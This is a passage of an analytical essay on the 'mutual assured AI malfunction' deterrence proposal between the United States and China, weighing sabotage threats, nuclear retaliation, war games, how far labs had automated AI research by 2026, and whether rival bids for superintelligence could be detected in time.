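The escalation ladder is meant to close this gap. MIRI accepts that an attacker who starts small can show its determination step by step until the target takes it seriously. IAPS makes a similar point about Beijing, whose many past "final warnings" have often come to nothing. A cyberattack followed by a more damaging one would be harder to dismiss than another warning. But each step gives the target time to repair and harden its project, and a target that has withstood several mild attacks may doubt that severe ones will follow.

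Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China will come to expect a US superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, Delaney sees a 60 percent chance that China will attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, which makes the combined probability 42 percent. A government that risked only its project would accept those odds. If a failed bid also brought war, lowering the value of failure from 30 to −400 as in the earlier example, the probability of sabotage needed to deter a bid for the modest prize would fall to 10 percent, and the threat would deter. It would still not deter a bid for the enormous prize, which would require a probability of 68 percent.

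Delaney also relies on the American fear of war, and puts the chance that Washington would back down at 60 percent, which makes the whole sequence about 25 percent likely. These probabilities are one researcher's guesses, and Delaney treats them as largely independent although they affect each other. If Beijing expects Washington to escalate, for instance, it is less likely to attack.

### Deterring the saboteur

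Wildeford and Delaney argue that maiming attacks can themselves be deterred, because a country making a bid for superintelligence can threaten to retaliate against a rival that sabotages it. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration's statement of nuclear policy, as an example. Under that policy, the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

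A small risk of nuclear war is enough to change the calculation. Suppose China's loss from such a war would be 10,000, ten times its loss from being dominated. Each percentage point of risk of nuclear war then adds 100 to K. The third column shows how sure China must be that the American bid would succeed before China would attack, with e = 0.5 and L = 1,000.

| Chance that the attack leads to nuclear war | K from this risk alone | China attacks if π exceeds |
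|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 20% |
| 2% | 200 | 40% |
| 4% | 400 | 80% |
| 5% or more | 500 or more | Never |

American policy leaves the size of this risk uncertain. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review reserved nuclear use for "extreme circumstances", which it said could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on civilian infrastructure. The Biden administration's 2022 review kept a role for nuclear weapons in deterring a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with very serious consequences. Neither review says whether an attack on an AI data centre would qualify. Quietly corrupting a training run doesn't resemble a strategic attack, but shutting down the power grid to stop the run might look like one.

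China has pledged since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. If Washington believes the pledge, it has less reason to fear a nuclear response to a cyberattack than Beijing has. But many American analysts doubt that China would always keep it, especially if an attack endangered its nuclear forces. Even a conventional response could do serious damage, since China has missiles that can hit American bases across the western Pacific. China's main long-range missiles, the DF-5B and DF-41, carry nuclear warheads, so American commanders who saw one approaching the mainland would have strong reason to assume the attack was nuclear.

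The threat to retaliate also has to be credible. If China disabled one data centre without killing anyone, a nuclear response would invite the destruction of American cities over a building that the United States could replace. A proportionate response, such as a cyberattack on a Chinese data centre, would be much more believable. The nuclear threat might still work, because a 5 percent chance that events run out of control (last row of the table) could be enough to deter China's leaders even if they don't expect a nuclear response.

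Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can deter without a precise red line, and they cite American nuclear policy as evidence. US generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and nobody has tested where the line is. The example supports their point, but the threat in it protects American infrastructure. If vague nuclear threats deter Chinese cyberattacks on the power grid, they may also deter attacks on the power supply of an American superintelligence project.

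Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack that sabotages its AI projects, harden its data centres and make its progress hard for outsiders to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff without agreed red lines or escalation ladders, and say it would preserve the chance of an American victory. For those who would rather see the United States race, Delaney's separate essay likewise recommends a credible commitment to severe retaliation.

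If only one country adopts this strategy, it can bid for AGI while its rival stays deterred. If both adopt it successfully, neither sabotages the other, and both again face the payoff table in which each does better by racing. Restraint under MAIM requires both countries to tolerate attacks on their own projects, or at least not escalate in response.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called threats to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be proportionate self-defence, and they argue that norms will come to allow it. If this view became widely shared, it would lower K, because a target that accepted the attack as legitimate would be less likely to retaliate and other countries would be less likely to impose sanctions. But the country that loses its project is the least likely to accept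 this view, because its leaders would have to explain to their own public why they let an enemy destroy one of their own companies' data centres.

Domestic politics could also stop a government from giving in. Wildeford and Delaney note that opponents might portray negotiating under threat as weak and as surrendering to blackmail, though public opposition to war could make the government more willing to concede. Delaney suggests that an American president could avoid the problem by attributing a slowdown to the country's own safety concerns.

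### What states have risked before

Mazarr points out that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared a rival's rise. But Delaney observes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict, which is more reassuring for anyone planning a bid to reach AGI first. The attacks on Iraqi and Iranian nuclear sites were all against countries that could not respond with nuclear weapons.

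The United States held back from attacking China even before China had nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered military action against the sites where China was building its first atomic bomb. They sounded out the Soviet Union about cooperating, but Moscow showed no interest. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb the following month. The officials thought a Chinese bomb was dangerous, but they did not expect it to give China control of the world. Leaders who expected superintelligence to give a rival that control might decide differently.

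An attack is much easier to contemplate once a war has started. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 were part of its retaliation for an American and Israeli attack on its military and senior leaders, according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. Iran was already at war with the United States, so the strikes added relatively little to the danger it faced. Delaney expects that attacks on AI infrastructure in America would likewise seem less outlandish if China and the United States were fighting over Taiwan. The Iranian strikes are therefore weak evidence that either side would carry out its threat under a peacetime arrangement.

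The strikes also had targets outside the United States. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. If American companies moved their most advanced work to the Gulf, China could attack it without attacking American soil, which would probably lower K. The host country would then bear much of the risk of the US–China contest.

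### Whether it matters who did it

Wildeford and Delaney list the difficulty of attributing attacks as one of MAIM's weaknesses. They argue that an advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communication patterns, and that some attacks might have no identifiable operator. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither attribution nor retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right on the narrow point that the saboteur doesn't have to trace anyone, because it knows whose project it is attacking. Secrecy also makes the threat of sabotage more credible. Suppose the attacker would lose 20 by carrying out an attack and a further 400 to retaliation if the victim identified it. With a 10 percent chance of identification, K is 60, and with e = 0.5 and L = 1,000 the attack is worthwhile once π exceeds 12 percent. With a 90 percent chance, K rises to 380 and π has to exceed 76 percent.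 Wildeford and Delaney's own objection depends on the threat of retaliation, which difficult attribution weakens.

Early sabotage is also supposed to serve as a warning, and secrecy makes that harder. A developer that blames a failed training run on a software error won't know it has been warned. One that suspects sabotage but can't identify the source doesn't know which government to negotiate with or what that government wants. To work as a warning, an attack has to be traceable, which exposes the attacker to retaliation.

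An attacker can try to warn its victim without putting the victim's government under as much pressure at home to respond. Its intelligence service might leave enough evidence for the victim's experts to identify the source but too little for a public accusation, or a diplomat might admit privately what the government denies in public. This works only if the victim believes the private message, and a third country could exploit the confusion over who was responsible. Delaney argues that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it cannot otherwise compete. If Russia did so and Washington blamed Beijing, China might suffer retaliation even though it had kept to the arrangement.

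### What people do in war games

Researchers have used war games to see how people might make these decisions. In RAND's Infinite Potential series, players spend two hours on an imagined crisis around the arrival of AGI. Rich Girven reports 52 runs across nine scenarios and over 1,400 player hours, averaging about 13 players per run.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario closest to a bid for AGI. The players advised the US president in a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser. They first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for government support after passing a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI.

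Players disagreed about what China would gain by reaching AGI first. Those who expected a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. This fits the attack rule's prediction, with a larger L outweighing a larger K. The players also wanted a way to find out quickly whether such an advantage would last, so many of them did not treat the winner-take-all belief as settled.

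The players who worried most about AI safety leaned towards an understanding with China, even if the United States gave up some of its advantage, while those who put the threat from China first favoured countering Chinese progress or speeding up their own. This is a problem for premise 4. The best-documented fear in Beijing is of losing control of AI, and under MAIM that fear is supposed to give China a reason to attack. If Chinese officials reason as the safety-minded players did, it will lead them to seek an agreement before attacking. But the game included no Chinese decision-makers, and its players faced a rival that had just started a project rather than one about to finish.

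Another game, Intelligence Rising, typically has four teams, representing governments such as the United States and China as well as technology firms. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that teams playing governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes resort to military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", and the game's developers say that this concern has grown over time. Some players therefore take a step that Wildeford and Delaney doubt leaders would take, but they do so far less reliably than deterrence requires.

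In the two war games that Abecassis describes, covert sabotage slowed both countries without stopping either. Players evidently saw little downside to sabotage, but they used it as an ordinary tool of competition, not as a threat reserved for a bid to win the race. Abecassis calls the resulting dynamic stable, though the two countries were still racing at a slower pace.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a third RAND report in the same series, covers four runs in which players formed a simulated committee of the president's most senior security officials. Working out who was responsible for the crisis was key to shaping their response. Real officials who need the same information may hesitate to retaliate for anonymous sabotage, which gives some support to the view that secrecy lowers K.

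Players' decisions are the least reliable product of a war game. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, much of a game's value, especially if it is played only once or twice, lies in how and why players reach those decisions. Players bring professional habits and attitudes to risk that might never come up in an interview, and they have to act on them under pressure. Running a game several times, by the same account, averages out some of the players' quirks but never all of them. Six runs of Two Moonshots can therefore show that people who advise on security disagree about first-mover advantage, but not how likely a president would be to order an attack. Players may also be bolder than leaders, who would have to live with any deaths their decisions caused.

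### Why nobody has made the threat openly

In April 2025 Abecassis asked why the United States and China were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI, apart from American export controls. The attack rule suggests that an attack is not yet worthwhile. If leaders see only a 5 percent chance that a rival's current work will end in domination, an attack with e = 0.5 and L = 1,000 reduces their expected loss by only 25, and they would lose more than that from almost any overt attack. If this explanation is right, threats should appear as a recursion comes closer.

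The absence of open threats has two other possible explanations. Leaders may not believe that AI could bring domination, in which case they may never make such threats. Or sabotage may already be under way in secret, and outsiders would see little of it if it succeeded. The absence of open threats is therefore poor evidence of what either government would do in an emergency, though it does mean that neither has yet tried to make its resolve common knowledge.

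Americans outside government have begun to discuss attacks more openly. In *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official now at CNAS, considers what the United States should do if China is about to reach AGI first. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes calls for preparations up to and including strikes on Chinese data centres. Stokes also discusses sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, and thinks that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". That is a much lower estimate of K than Wildeford and Delaney give for China. If both estimates are right, the United States would risk far less by sabotaging a Chinese project than China would by sabotaging an American one.

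The proposal reached Chinese audiences within a day or so. The news outlet Kankan News reported that Stokes wanted the Pentagon and other agencies to start assessing what intelligence they would need for a strike. It presented the report as proof of America's "black hand", and its headline cited a Chinese AI expert who attributed such reckless talk to American anxiety. Beijing can now have little doubt that some Americans would consider an attack. But a think tank cannot commit a president to one, and a threat that sounds like plain hostility gives China no assurance that it will be safe if it holds back.

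Export controls are the one open measure that already slows a rival's AI. Abecassis's question presents them as a milder relative of sabotage, while IAPS groups them with sanctions and proxy wars as pressure that countries may apply alongside maiming attacks. Export controls differ from sabotage partly in law. A government that forbids its companies to sell chips doesn't damage or break into anything in the other country, so the target has less justification for a violent response. But the two can have a similar effect on a project, because a developer is short of the same computing power whether it never receives 100,000 chips or loses them in an explosion.

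Even blocking chip exports, a mild form of impairment, can be dangerous. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation with 12 players, including former government officials, academics and AI researchers. The American and Chinese teams both believed that reaching AGI first would bring them unimaginable power and riches. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The increased risk reflects the moderator's expert judgement about China rather than a decision by the Chinese team.

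US chip export controls show that Washington will accept economic losses and Chinese anger to slow Chinese AI, which is modest evidence of American will. They are less useful as a deterrent because they apply whether or not China makes a bid for superintelligence. If China expects to go without the best American chips either way, the controls give it no reason to hold back. To make them the kind of threat MAIM requires, Washington would have to leave some controls unused, or offer to lift them, for as long as China held back.

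## Whether a bid can be seen in time

A government that is able and willing to wreck a rival's project still cannot stop one it learns about too late. Premise 5 requires each side to notice the other's bid while an attack could still stop it. Whether they can depends on where the red line is and how much outsiders can learn about work inside a laboratory.

### What a red line has to do

Three of MIRI's conditions for deterrence concern the red line. A country must not be able to reach the forbidden result without crossing it, the other side must be able to see when the line is crossed, and the two governments must be able to tell each other clearly where it is.

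A nuclear attack meets all of these conditions. Wildeford and Delaney note that nuclear powers let their rivals have nuclear weapons but know to retaliate if a rival launches them, and can see the missiles in time to do so. For most other countries, merely building a bomb crosses the line, and Wildeford and Delaney consider that clear and visible too.

An intelligence recursion is hard to observe because the chips that run thousands of automated AI researchers can also answer customers' questions or write ordinary software, and the building looks the same from outside either way. To detect one, a foreign intelligence agency has to find out what the AI systems are working on and how much people still direct them.

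A developer may also be able to get around the line. If a laboratory leaves nearly all its research to AI systems but has a few people approve the main decisions, its research is not fully autonomous, yet it may gain most of the speed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised a similar problem in its May 2026 review of a risk report from Anthropic. It objected that Anthropic's argument left out how much AI could speed up AI research before fully automating it.

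### Automation by degrees

Wildeford and Delaney, like MIRI, warn of "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps too small to justify a response. MIRI compares this to the problems of deterrence in Ukraine and Taiwan. A company can produce the same pattern unintentionally by automating a little more of its AI research each month to keep up with competitors. If research becomes 10 percent faster every month, it is about three times as fast after a year, though no single month stands out.

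Automating the last portions of research work speeds research up the most. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work in almost no time, while people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast, ignoring the time experiments take to run.

| AI's share of the research work | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

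Because a laboratory's speed rises most steeply as it nears full automation, MAIM's proponents have good reason to worry more about full automation than about the early stages. But a laboratory that had automated 99 percent of its work would already be a hundred times as fast, and a rival that waited for the last 1 percent would probably act too late.

MIRI's David Abecassis makes the same complaint about timing. He argues that a rival that waits until a developer has deployed AI systems capable of a recursion is responding at the last possible moment. The gap between a permitted use, such as autonomous software development, and a decisive one, such as a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal, could be very short. The rival would have to monitor the project more closely and react faster than seems practical.

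The two governments could draw the line earlier and forbid models capable of a recursion, whether or not anyone uses them for one, but Abecassis sees problems with that too. A model that programs better will usually be better at AI research, so the line would catch ordinary commercial products. Developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and a model can gain abilities after training, when developers refine it or give it software for working through long tasks. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

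Abecassis therefore prefers much earlier lines, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can see both more easily, but a ban at that stage would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. It might also have to cover ever smaller data centres as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for a given level of capability.

### How far laboratories had automated AI research by late 2026

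By late 2026 at least one leading laboratory was using AI as far more than an ordinary assistant. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The company's engineers were producing on average eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic also wrote that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor autonomously. Barrett's *AI is now building its own successor* (2026) reports that two disclosures from leading laboratories, made in the same week in September, described AI as increasingly building its next version.

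The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of this acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

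The estimate is uncertain. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the team included other laboratories' models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, the other being more computing power for training, so to double the total on their own they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

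√(labour × computing power).

If computing power stays the same, labour has to increase four to nine times, which is the square of two to three. Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. In the table above, a tenfold speedup corresponds to AI doing 90 percent of the work.

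Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar projection by the writer Benjamin Todd that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and come close to full automation by the end of the year.

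On this evidence, Anthropic had not crossed MAIM's main red line, although AI was probably already causing most of the acceleration in its research. A Chinese analyst who applied the red line's definition strictly would have had nothing to report, and would have left out a great deal that bore on whether the United States was pulling away.

Disagreement over Anthropic's rules shows how hard it is to tell whether a developer has crossed a line of this kind. The company meets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The filing for its stock market listing stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra reads METR's findings as evidence that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*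 (2026) considers it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Well-informed people disagree even though the company was cooperating with them. Washington and Beijing would have to settle the same question without their rival's cooperation.

### Months, ambiguity and dialogue

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the objection about timing that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, not the days or weeks that Abecassis fears. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article also expects a recursion to take months and to be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage".

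Even if a recursion takes months, a rival may not have time to detect and stop it. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, about 16 weeks after it assessed them. If a recursion took six months and a foreign government needed as long as METR to understand what was happening, the government would have about ten weeks left to decide, attack and, if necessary, attack again. If the recursion took three months, the assessment would come after it was over. An intelligence agency might accept weaker evidence and work faster, but it would not have METR's access. Gradual automation also makes it hard to say when a recursion begins.

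Hendrycks and Khoja's second reply is that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. One of their examples is the vague American threat against anyone who attacks the power grid. They also compare red lines to law. Deliberately vague words such as "reasonable" still restrain people, they argue, while tax law, which depends on precise rules, is unusually fragile.

These examples involve a different kind of ambiguity. When a power grid fails, the victim knows that something has happened, and the attacker is unsure only about the response. During a recursion, the state threatening sabotage may not know that anything has happened. A court usually applies the word "reasonable" after the event, with evidence from both sides, whereas a government under MAIM has to judge an unfinished project from whatever its spies have found. Ambiguity about the response can make a country more cautious, but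 it does not help anyone detect a bid.

Dialogue better answers some of the objections. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with an ambiguous line and have the two governments clarify how they would respond to particular developments in continuing talks. The comment defending MAIM suggests using both official channels and unofficial meetings of experts. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a recursion is too close to superintelligence to serve as the line, greater transparency could help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins.

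A laboratory could keep a few people nominally in charge so that its research doesn't count as autonomous. To address this, the governments could agree, for example, to count research as autonomous when AI does more than a certain share of it, or when it goes more than a certain number of times faster than before. This rule would be harder to evade, but each government would need to measure the share or the speed inside the other's laboratories. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities models need for AI research are becoming harder to measure, even in public models.

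### What outsiders can observe

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the two countries are likely to misjudge each other's progress for four reasons.

One problem is that each state would be watching poor proxies for the other's progress. *Superintelligence Strategy* emphasises chips, computing power and data centres, which are large and fairly visible. Arnold thinks that new algorithms, model architectures and more efficient use of data may matter just as much, and none of these shows up in a satellite image. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent far less than American developers on comparable systems, senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

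Released models are also a poor proxy for a lab's progress. Mowshowitz notes that anyone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only from data on the models the company uses internally. Some specialists had not expected it; the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

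Arnold's second reason is speed. A laboratory might make a breakthrough and deploy it before its rivals understand what it has done. If progress came in a burst of hours or days, espionage and inspection would be too slow. A government that detected signs of an approaching breakthrough could wait for better information and risk losing everything, or attack on the information it had.

The third problem is decentralisation. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories that develop frontier models, and more in allied countries, some of which spread their work over several sites. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted verification to help once development needs less centralisation, but Arnold objects that such tools do not yet exist and may arrive too late. Decentralisation is less of a problem for detecting a recursion than for detecting AI research in general. Running thousands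 of AI systems as researchers takes so many chips that an agency could concentrate on the largest sites, as long as better algorithms did not reduce the number of chips needed too far.

Arnold expects China to have an easier time detecting an American bid for AGI than the United States would have detecting a Chinese one, because security at Western laboratories is lax and an authoritarian state can watch its own citizens and visitors more closely. American analysts can study the models that Chinese companies publish, but these reveal little about what the companies keep private. China can probably do less lasting damage to an American project than the United States can do to a Chinese one, but it may detect a bid sooner.

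The last reason is that spying on a project to judge its progress is hard to distinguish from spying to copy it, because the same documents serve both purposes. METR's investigation is an unusually clear example. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A Chinese agency that obtained the full report would learn both how close Anthropic was to a recursion and how to catch up.

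A laboratory therefore has good commercial and national reasons to hide what its rival most needs to see. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, says outsiders rarely see the companies' work on self-improving AI. Arnold adds that a government might spread false information to make its programme look less advanced and avoid sabotage. During the Cold War, the superpowers tacitly tolerated some spying on each other's arsenals, though botched missions occasionally nearly caused escalation. It is unclear whether the US or China would tolerate spying that could also help its rival take the lead.

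Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They may be right, and a race without MAIM could well be worse. But an arrangement that rests on the threat of sabotage still requires each side to see the other's bids, even if those bids would be just as hard to see without the arrangement.

### A model of hidden bids

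Political scientists have studied this problem with nuclear weapons. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) model a country that can secretly invest in military power and a rival that can attack before the investment pays off. They point out that most large and rapid shifts in power result from a government's decision to arm, which a threat can influence. Earlier theories held that such a shift was enough to cause a preventive war.

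If the rival can see the investment, there is peace. The first country knows it would be attacked before it gained anything, so it doesn't invest, and the rival has no reason to attack. If the investment is hidden, the country may try to arm before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, sometimes hitting a country that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro illustrate the danger with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active programme to build nuclear weapons.

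Some countries would not invest even in secret. In the appendix, Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Known Unknowns*, give the condition as

δ[*w*(1) − *w*(0)] ≤ *k*,

where *w*(1) and *w*(0) are what the country could expect from a later war with and without the new weapons, δ is the weight it gives to the future, and *k* is the cost of the investment. The winner-take-all belief makes *w*(1) very large, so a government that holds it will fail this condition unless the investment is ruinously expensive.

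A simplified version with numbers shows how the rest of the model works. Suppose a successful secret bid is worth 100 to the suspect and costs 10, and an attack would cost the suspect 50 whether or not it was bidding. The watching state finds proof of a real bid with probability *d*, never finds false proof, and always stops a bid by attacking. If it attacks only when it has proof, the suspect can expect

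100(1 − *d*) − 50*d* − 10

from a bid. This is positive only if *d* is below 60 percent. Above that, the suspect doesn't bid and nobody attacks, so the watcher's view does not have to be perfect.

If *d* is only 40 percent, a bid is worth 30 on average when the watcher attacks only after proof, so a suspect that expected this would always bid. But a watcher that expected the suspect to bid would attack without proof, and if it always attacked, the suspect would gain nothing by bidding. Neither side can therefore stick to one choice. In equilibrium, the watcher attacks 75 percent of the time when it has found nothing, and the suspect bids just often enough that the watcher has no reason to prefer attacking or waiting. The suspect's rate depends on how sure the watcher must be that a bid is under way before an attack is worthwhile.

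| Chance of a bid that makes an attack worthwhile | How often the suspect bids | Share of attacks without proof that hit a country with no bid |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 53% | 60% |
| 20% | 29% | 80% |

The second row describes a watcher that loses half as much by attacking. The suspect bids less often, but more of the attacks are mistaken. Debs and Monteiro find the same for more effective preventive wars, since a state that gains more by attacking will do so on weaker suspicion. If a state loses little by covert sabotage, MAIM's threat is easier to believe, but it is also easier for that state to attack a rival that has kept to the arrangement.

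This model resembles MAIM more closely than any other standard model of deterrence does. In both, one state threatens to attack another before a project is finished rather than retaliate afterwards, and the threat works only if the project is visible. Both also depend on a delay. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, David Lake calls the lag between an investment and its military effect the model's key innovation, because it opens a window for preventive war. In MAIM, the window is the months that Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take.

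The comparison has limits. Under MAIM, each country is both suspect and watcher. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge that a country is relatively more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, so the country that is ahead may be the likelier attacker. Debs and Monteiro's model also assumes that a government decides to arm. If companies automate their research step by step for commercial reasons, the shift in power looks more like the economic growth described in older theories, and there may be no decision for a threat to prevent.

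### What an alarm is worth

Real intelligence agencies also raise false alarms. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) analyse a variant of the model in which the watcher's intelligence can err in either direction and some suspects would lose a great deal by opening their facilities to inspection. An AI company with valuable secrets would be one of these, so its refusal to let inspectors in would not prove that it was hiding anything dangerous.

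Arnold gives the example of a false alarm in which American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a new model architecture that put China in the lead.

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 5 percent chance that China has started a secret bid. American intelligence would detect a real bid 80 percent of the time, but it would also raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there is no bid. In 1,000 such situations, it would on average detect 40 of the 50 real bids and raise 95 false alarms, so only about 30 percent of its alarms would be correct.

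| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bid | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No bid | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are real, so an alarm means about a 30 percent chance of a bid. The intelligence is fairly accurate, but situations without a bid are so much more common that they produce most of the alarms.

If a government would lose 1,000 by being dominated and 200 by attacking, and an attack works half the time, the attack rule requires it to be at least 40 percent sure that a bid is real before it attacks. One alarm does not make it that sure, so it holds back even when the bid is real. A rival that understood this would not expect one alarm to lead to an attack, so the threat would not deter it.

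If the government thinks defeat would be twice as bad, it needs to be only 20 percent sure of a bid before attacking, so the same alarm now leads it to attack. It then attacks 40 of the 50 real bids, but about 70 percent of its attacks are mistaken. Because attacks work only half the time, it stops just 20 of the 50 bids, or 40 percent, which is too few to deter a bid for even the modest prize considered earlier. A country that holds back still has a one-in-ten chance of being attacked, so it gains less by doing so.

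Waiting for a second alarm from an independent source of the same quality would help. Two alarms would raise the chance of a real bid to 77 percent, enough for the more cautious government to act. But only 64 percent of real bids would trigger both alarms, and the wait might use up much of the time available. The sources also may not be independent if two agencies are looking at the same power lines and cooling equipment.

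An alarm also implies a higher chance of a bid when a bid already seemed likely. If public reports of faster automation led Washington to raise its initial estimate from 5 to 20 percent, a single alarm would raise it further to 67 percent. The cautious government would then attack too, even though its intelligence had not improved, and one time in three there would be no bid.

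## Whether the standoff rewards striking first

Two governments can see each other's projects clearly and still fight if each expects to do better by striking first. Premise 6 holds that mutual sabotage gives neither of them this incentive. The RAND critics of MAIM think it does create the incentive, and Mazarr considers this the proposal's worst fault.

### What a secure second strike does

In a crisis, a government weighs what it would lose by attacking first (X) against what it would lose if it waited and the rival attacked (Y). Attacking first becomes the better choice once the chance of a rival attack exceeds X/Y.

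| Standoff | Loss from attacking first (X) | Loss if the rival attacks first (Y) | Attack first if the chance of a rival attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have a secure second strike | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% (never) |
| A first strike disarms the rival | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |

In the first row, both countries have nuclear forces that would survive a surprise attack, so the side that strikes first suffers about as much as the side that waits. The standoff is crisis stable because neither side's leaders have a reason to hurry, and each side knows this about the other.

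In the second row, a surprise attack would destroy most of the rival's weapons, so a government has reason to strike first if it sees just over a 30 percent chance of being attacked. One side's suspicion can also raise the other's. A government that sees a 20 percent chance of attack may put its forces on alert. The rival notices, raises its own estimate from 20 to 35 percent, and now has reason to attack. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

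A state whose AI project has been sabotaged could usually still retaliate, although Hendrycks and Khoja insist that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. The hackers, agents and missiles that carry out maiming attacks are not inside the data centres, so if China wrecks an American training cluster, the United States can still wreck a Chinese one. In the earlier example of two nine-month delays, China gained a lead by attacking but lost it as soon as the United States responded. If both governments expect a response in kind, neither gains much by sabotaging first.

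### How finishing first could disarm the threat

The main objection, made by Mazarr, is that a side could also move first by reaching superintelligence before its rival attacks, and could then prevent the attack. He concludes that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither superpower being able to get away with a first strike. Under MAIM, he argues, both would stand ready to launch one. Mazarr admits that both superpowers experimented with weapons and doctrines for fighting a nuclear war, but he thinks their senior leaders always knew that a large attack would be futile.

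Under nuclear deterrence, a country that builds another hundred warheads remains as vulnerable as before. Under MAIM, a country's vulnerability might end on the day its AI project succeeds, so its rival has a deadline for sabotaging it. Rehman and colleagues expect each side to watch the other's AI development "with an intensity verging on paranoia" because neither could tell when the critical moment had come. They warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

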